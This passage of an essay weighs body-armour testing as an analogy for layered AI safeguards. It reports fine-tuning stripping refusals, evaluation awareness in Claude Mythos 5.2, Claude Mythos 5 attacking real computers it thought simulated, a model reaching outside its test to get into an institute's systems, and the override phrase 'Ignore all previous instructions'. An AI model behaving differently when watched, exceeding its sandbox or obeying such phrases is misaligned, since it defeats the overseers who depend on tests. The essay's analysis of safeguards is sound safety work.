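Unlike the vest in NIJ's archive, a model's weights do not change in storage. If an unaltered model's safeguard has become weaker, something else must have changed.

Companies let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, and this can weaken its safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a current OpenAI model, on ten harmful examples. This cost less than 20 cents and removed most of the model's refusals. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless instructions also weakened the refusals, though less. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit-breaking wore off in much the same way.

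The harmless case is more like Zylon, because nobody intends the damage or has a reason to look for it. If a bank fine-tunes a model to answer questions about mortgages, its staff will check those answers, but they probably won't ask the model how to make a nerve agent. The 2023 experiment used older models, and newer ones may hold up better, but a developer cannot assume so without testing the versions that customers have trained.

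Refusals can also weaken within a single conversation. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were sometimes less reliable in long exchanges. This kind of wear disappears when the user starts a new chat, but testers who use only short conversations will miss it and overrate the safeguard.

A safeguard can also weaken when a developer carries it over to a stronger model. Suppose a classifier misses one harmful answer in 100. If one in 20 of the old model's harmful answers is good enough to help a novice, then one in 2,000 is both useful and missed. If half of the new model's harmful answers are good enough, the figure rises to one in 200. The classifier would get the same score as before, but ten times as many useful harmful answers would get past it.

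Monitors that read a model's written reasoning are becoming less useful as newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

Protection can also improve from one model to the next. The UK government reported that its testers took longer to find a universal jailbreak for a newer model, but they could only learn this by attacking the new system.

### Models that recognise a test

A safeguard can also pass a test and fail in use without having weakened. This can happen when a model recognises that it may be in a test, which is called evaluation awareness, and behaves differently there. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested in 96 per cent of cases in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

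This does not show that the model behaved well because it was suspicious. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and if it also considers this in nearly all its ordinary work, its behaviour in the test may be a fair guide. The risk arises if it has this thought more often in tests than in ordinary work.

For example, suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1 per cent of tasks when it suspects a test and in 5 per cent when it does not. If it is suspicious in 96 per cent of test tasks and 10 per cent of real ones, the two rates are

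in testing: 0.96 × 0.1% + 0.04 × 5% ≈ 0.3%

in use: 0.10 × 0.1% + 0.90 × 5% ≈ 4.5%

The model would misbehave fifteen times as often in use as in testing. These rates are invented, and nobody has published the real ones for Mythos 5.2.

Testers could separately examine the tasks where the model voiced no suspicion of being tested. But only about 40 in 1,000 tasks would qualify, and finding no misbehaviour in 40 tasks still leaves an upper bound of 7 per cent on the rate of misbehaviour. A model might also suspect a test without saying so.

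A model that suspects it is being tested can behave worse as well as better. Claude Mythos 5, for example, attacked real computers partly because it thought they were simulated. A model that treats a test as a game may do things it would refuse to do if it thought the situation was real, and the test would then overstate the danger.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer parallel than armour to a model that recognises tests, because a vest cannot detect the clay block used to test it. The cars' software detected emissions tests and switched the full pollution controls on only then, which researchers helped to expose by measuring the exhaust on the road. Volkswagen's engineers built the software to do this, whereas a model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In both cases, the remedy is to measure behaviour in ordinary use. A model can also be given tests built so closely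 from real work that it cannot tell the difference.

### What retesting and incident reports can catch

Repeating a test helps when something has changed since the last one, but not when the test left something out.

| Problem | What changed after the original test | Whether repeating the test would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Moisture in Zylon | The fibre | Yes, if testers shoot used vests |
| The slanting shot in Forest Hills | Nothing | No, because the test has no shots at that angle |
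| Fine-tuning by a customer | The model | Yes, if testers attack the customer's version |
| An old classifier on a stronger model | The answers it has to check | Yes, if testers judge how useful the missed answers are |
| Evaluation awareness | Nothing | No, because the model may recognise the repeat too |

Testers need to test the system that people are using. NIJ had to ask police departments for their vests, destroy them and pay for replacements, and it got less than a sixth of the sample it wanted. An AI developer can attack its own live service at any time without damaging it. The developer can also fine-tune a copy on typical customer data before offering fine-tuning to anyone, much as laboratories now tumble a vest before shooting it.

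Incidents can reveal what the test left out, but with armour they come slowly. Vests had saved about 1,000 American officers from gunfire by 2001, an average of fewer than 40 a year across all makes. By March 2004 NIJ knew of three apparent penetrations among more than 240,000 Zylon vests, but bullets had hit very few of those vests, so the low count did not show that they were reliable.

A popular AI service faces far more attacks, and the company records them, so it could notice a weakness within days. The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* treats investigating incidents as a separate part of oversight, alongside audits before release and monitoring in use. The institute has also described an incident in which its staff accidentally set up an unsolvable hacking test, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing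 systems. According to the institute, this did no damage and set off a security alert, even though nobody had designed the test to look for that behaviour.

Incident reports still miss many safeguard failures. A person who gets a working recipe for a poison will not tell the company that made the model, and if the model's weights are public, the company has no records to search.

Injury reports also come too late to protect the people injured. If the government's allegations about Toyobo were right, the company had evidence that Zylon degraded at least two years before the Forest Hills shooting. A reporting rule for AI should therefore cover a company's own unfavourable test results as well as the harm that outsiders notice.

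## How far body armour is evidence about AI

People who recommend layered AI safeguards by pointing to body armour rely on roughly this argument:

1. A defence suited to one threat can fail against another.
2. No single defence covers every threat.
3. Layers can cover one another's gaps.
4. Testers can find a defence's limits before anyone relies on it.
5. AI safeguards resemble armour in these respects.

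*Flak Jackets, Soft Body Armour and Rifle Plates as a Guide to Layered AI Safeguards* concludes that developers should layer their safeguards and find out before release how each one fails. Its claims about armour could all be true and still have no bearing on software, so the argument depends heavily on how closely AI safeguards resemble armour. Those claims also need checking, because the historical record supports some of them much better than others.

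### What the record of armour supports

The flak jacket proves that a defence suited to one threat can fail against another, because that claim needs only one example. AI developers already have their own example in O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which resisted retraining but could still use the answer when given a passage that contained it.

Body armour is weak evidence that no single defence covers every threat. Bullets fall roughly into an order of penetrating power, so a plate that stops a rifle bullet will also stop pistol bullets and shell fragments. Soldiers wear fabric as well mainly because plates over the whole torso would weigh too much. A tank can carry the weight, so one thick layer of steel protects its crew from all of these threats. AI threats have no such order. A filter that stops a trained chemist may do nothing about an agent that deletes a customer's files.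 Better evidence comes from AI itself, since British government testers had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested by the end of 2025.

Layers of armour cover one another's gaps only where they overlap. *Armor Faulted in Some U.S. Deaths* (Associated Press, 2006) describes an unreleased Pentagon study of 93 fatal torso wounds to Marines in Iraq between March 2003 and June 2005. In 74 of them, the bullet or fragment hit a shoulder or another part of the torso that the ceramic plates did not cover. By February 2006, Marines in Fallujah also had side plates, according to Skelton's *Marines in Iraq now have all sides covered* (2006).

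The study exaggerates the gap because it covers only the 93 Marines who died, and a Marine whose plate stopped the bullet usually lived. It does show where the remaining fatal wounds were.

Only tests on AI can settle whether AI safeguards cover one another's gaps. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which one model had seven layers of protection against jailbreaks and the attacker adapted to them. In all fifteen pairs of layers that the researchers could measure, the two layers tended to fail together, with correlations from 0.30 to 0.75 (0 means unrelated failures and 1 means identical ones).

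If two filters each miss 10 per cent of attacks, a correlation of 0.30 between their misses raises the share that gets past both from 1 per cent to 3.7 per cent, and a correlation of 0.75 raises it to nearly 8 per cent. Most of the overlap disappeared when the researchers compared attacks of similar difficulty, so the layers may have had no defect in common, and some attacks may have been harder for all of them to stop. The researchers concluded that they could not tell from their data which explanation was right.

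Testing has a mixed record. Police Chief Magazine's *Officer Safety Corner* cites FBI data with only one case between 1987 and 2012 in which a bullet went through a vest rated to stop it and killed the officer. That is impressive, although the count leaves out survivors such as the officer in Forest Hills. Zylon and the Marines' unprotected sides count against testing. In 2003 the plates visibly left the sides uncovered, but only a study of Marines who had died showed how much this mattered.

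### Relevant and superficial likenesses

In an argument from analogy, we see that two things share some features and infer that they also share another, which we have observed in only one of them. The number of shared features is a poor measure of how strong such an argument is. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid listed several ways other planets resemble the Earth, such as orbiting the sun and turning on an axis, and thought it reasonable to suppose that they were inhabited.

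The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes stricter tests from the philosopher Mary Hesse, who required observable similarities, a causal link between those similarities and the feature being inferred, and no essential difference between the two cases. For example, physicists once understood heat by comparing it to a fluid. By Hesse's standard, the comparison became unacceptable when they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

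Hesse's rules would exclude some good arguments. Benjamin Franklin predicted that metal points would attract lightning because they attracted electricity in the laboratory, but he knew of no causal link between this attraction and the other properties that lightning and electricity shared. Paul Bartha's later account requires a clear connection of some kind in the familiar case and no "critical disanalogy", meaning a difference that would break that connection in the new case.

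Much of the likeness between armour and AI safeguards is superficial. People describe both in terms of "layers" and "attacks", but engineers could have chosen other words without changing how a classifier works. It is more useful to compare why a claim holds for armour with why the corresponding claim holds for AI safeguards.

| Claim about armour | Why it holds for armour | Whether the reason carries over to AI |
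|---|---|---|
| A vest can fail against a threat it was not made for | Designers choose materials for a particular kind of impact | Yes, since developers build a safeguard around particular kinds of request |
| Each ply weakens what reaches the next | Each ply takes energy from the bullet | Mostly no, since a recipe that gets past a filter is still complete |
| A plate can stop what a vest lets through | Ceramic and fabric fail for different reasons | Only where the safeguards also fail for different reasons |
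| A test predicts later performance | The same bullet at the same speed does much the same damage next year | Only for attacks that stay the same |

An analogy can be useful even if it does not show that its conclusion is probable. Charles Darwin thought that his comparison with animal breeding made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", which was enough to justify looking for better evidence. The comparison with armour similarly gives AI developers a reason to test combinations of safeguards, but they cannot use it to predict how well a particular combination will work.

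### How AI safeguards differ from a vest

Attacks on software are easy to find and copy, whereas bullets obey stable physics and a faster one has to be manufactured. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports that the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" could override a developer's instructions to OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024. Bloggers maintained lists of working jailbreaks, while each new defence took substantial effort and did not generalise well to other attacks.

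Software also fails differently from armour. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) distinguishes the random failures of hardware from the systematic failures of traditional software. A faulty program fails every time it receives the input that triggers the fault, and otherwise runs correctly. Language models are partly random, but a good universal jailbreak is close to a systematic failure. Testers can therefore use the results of 48 shots at a vest to help predict the next, but may learn very little from 48 failed jailbreaks about whether a new one will work.

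Copying also multiplies the harm. A vest protects one wearer, and even when 240,000 Zylon vests shared a weakness, each bullet could expose it in only one vest. Baldi and Segerie, who compare AI safeguards with the ways societies restrain dangerous people, note that AI systems, unlike brains, can be copied quickly and exactly. A flaw in one copy is therefore in every copy. However, developers can repair every copy on their own servers at once, whereas police departments had to replace their Zylon vests one by one.

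A police officer wants her vest to work, but the person using an AI system may want its safeguard to fail. The people the safeguard is meant to protect may never have used the system.

A vest is passive, but an AI model may itself be the source of the danger. Williams-King and colleagues find a closer parallel in malicious software. Some of it checks for signs that it is on a test machine, such as an unusually small hard drive, and behaves harmlessly if it finds them. Much Russian ransomware does nothing on a computer with a Russian keyboard. Eighty years of testing vests provides no evidence about a defence that could behave differently in the laboratory than in use.

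Finally, an officer usually knows when a bullet has gone through her vest. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that AI failures are increasingly hard to see, because a system can appear competent while it weakens its users' scepticism or stores unsafe information for later. Zylon vests are a partial parallel, since they weakened invisibly for years. But a bullet eventually revealed the weakness, and there may be no comparable event to expose an AI failure of this kind.

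### Borrowing from other fields

Many AI researchers want to learn from older industries, where engineers have decades of experience with dangerous systems. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) takes its questions from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and medical devices: whether a system behaves the same way each time, whether engineers understand and have bounded its failure modes, and how much harm a failure would do.

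A comparison can help even when the technologies are very different. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Hatz argues that, even without a close likeness, the comparison can supply concepts, warn of what will not work, and make ambitious policies easier to discuss. This is a reply to critics, who often object that nuclear weapons, unlike AI, are physical objects with a narrow purpose. Similarly, whether or not a jailbreak is much like a bullet, the idea of a rated threat is useful to AI testers.

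*Against most AI risk analogies*, an essay from an online forum, is more sceptical, arguing that people choose analogies for the picture they create. Someone who compares raising an AI to raising a chimpanzee, which may attack its owner as an adult, could equally have chosen a golden retriever. The same complaint applies to body armour, since a writer who preferred one strong barrier could have chosen a dam. The essay recommends direct arguments about AI instead. One reader replied that nobody can examine future systems directly, so predictions about them rest on intuition, which is "reasoning by analogy with extra steps". This is fair for systems that do not exist yet, but developers can test today's safeguards, and a good test should count for more than any analogy.

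People who borrow ideas from another field can also pick up ones that the field has moved beyond. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) describes the Swiss cheese model as an older one that assumes failures are random, and notes that safety science now studies how accidents emerge from a whole system instead.

### Fields with an intelligent opponent

Some critics would accept lessons only from fields that face an intelligent opponent. In his foreword to *Security Engineering*, Schneier writes that a reliable program has to work on "Murphy's computer", where things go wrong at random, while a secure program has to work on "Satan's computer", where someone clever makes them go wrong in the worst way at the worst time.

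Accidents and deliberate attacks also require different defences. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, give the example of a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a number calculated from the message, and the receiver can repeat the calculation to detect accidental damage. But someone who deliberately alters the message can calculate a new checksum. To guard against this, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

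Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show how a calculation that would be sound for earthquakes can fail against an opponent. Suppose an attacker has two plans, each of which would kill a million people if it succeeded. Plan A has a 30 per cent chance of success and plan B has a 60 per cent chance. The defender can either cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000 or cut the deaths from each plan to 200,000.

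An attacker who knows only these odds will choose B, so the defender should spend everything on B. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. He will use B in the 60 per cent of cases where it would, and try A in the rest. The expected numbers of lives saved are then

defending B alone: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

defending against both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

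The defender now does better by covering both plans, even though neither is more likely to work than before. This is a better argument for protecting several routes in AI than anything in the history of the flak jacket, because jailbreakers can also test an attack before relying on it.

Body armour is partly a contest with an intelligent opponent. An Army spokesman told CBS News that the service would not publicly discuss matters that might give the enemy insight into its capabilities. Marines in Iraq believed that snipers aimed at the head, neck and armpits, where armour left gaps. But someone attacking a chatbot can try a thousand prompts from home, without the risk to his life that a sniper takes with every shot. And the main threat to wearers of the flak jacket was shell fragments, which nobody can aim at gaps in the armour.

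The flak jacket is therefore a better guide to accidents than to attacks. It still has some use, because an AI agent can delete a database without anyone intending it. The critics are right about jailbreaks and about any model that might work against its own safeguards, but following their rule would mean losing useful lessons about ordinary mistakes.

### Staying out of range

Armour has sometimes been the wrong defence against a weapon. In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, European armourers thickened breastplates to stop musket balls, until the plates were too heavy to march in and most infantry gave them up. Soldiers relied on earthworks and distance instead. The bomber crews of 1943 also relied on distance, flying out of reach of infantry rifles.

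An AI developer can stay out of range by not building a dangerous system, or by building it and not releasing it. Software engineering has a less drastic precedent. Williams-King and colleagues describe decades of largely unsuccessful attempts to secure programs written in languages such as C, which let a mistake in one part of memory corrupt another. Programmers can avoid most of this problem by using a language that does not allow the mistake.

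Williams-King and colleagues also argue that when a failure would be catastrophic, engineers need mathematical guarantees or something close to them. Ordinary professional software has about 15 to 50 faults per 1,000 lines. NASA spent about $30 million a year on one program of 400,000 lines to cut the rate to 0.01 per 1,000, or about four faults in the whole program instead of at least 6,000. Nobody can offer a comparable guarantee for a large language model. If a single failure could kill many people, that is a strong reason to withhold the model until somebody can.

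Withholding a model also has weaknesses. Cannon brought down high medieval walls, and rifles later made distance much less safe. A company that keeps a model to itself still has to stop thieves from copying it and its own staff from misusing it, and a rival may release something similar. The nuclear history that Hatz reviews is not encouraging. The physicist Leó Szilárd tried to keep fission research secret before the atomic bomb existed, with limited success at best, and Soviet spies later got into the American bomb project. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

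These failures make it doubtful that one company could keep a technology from the world for long. They count less against a delay, which might give developers time to improve their safeguards even if a rival catches up a year later.

### Whether layers are enough for present systems

Those who favour releasing today's models behind layered safeguards can reasonably reply that most failures of present systems do limited harm, and that a company can repair its safeguards or withdraw the model. Withholding a model would also deprive everyone of its benefits, including people who use AI to find security flaws before criminals do. Dung and Mai argue that no single technique is dependable enough, so waiting for one perfect safeguard could mean waiting indefinitely.

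That last point supports using several layers rather than a single safeguard, but it does not show that layers are enough. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* calls a layered defence the most promising approach to the gravest risks from AI, but warns that a hostile AI might need to win in only one area, such as biology or hacking, to break the other defences.

The reply is most convincing for harms like fraud, where failures are frequent, visible and small, so a company can learn from them. It is much less convincing for help with a biological weapon, where the first failure could be catastrophic. It also does not cover models with published weights, which no company can withdraw.

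A good record so far is limited evidence of safety in such cases. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) compares AI companies with the organisations behind the Challenger space shuttle, the Three Mile Island reactor and the Boeing 737 MAX. Before Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers had found damaged booster rocket seals after earlier shuttle flights, and NASA had come to accept the damage because each shuttle had returned. The paper acknowledges that AI companies are more aware of such risks than NASA was, and that full evidence for its argument would exist only after a disaster. A developer can guard against the same habit by deciding before release which test results or incidents would make it withdraw the model.
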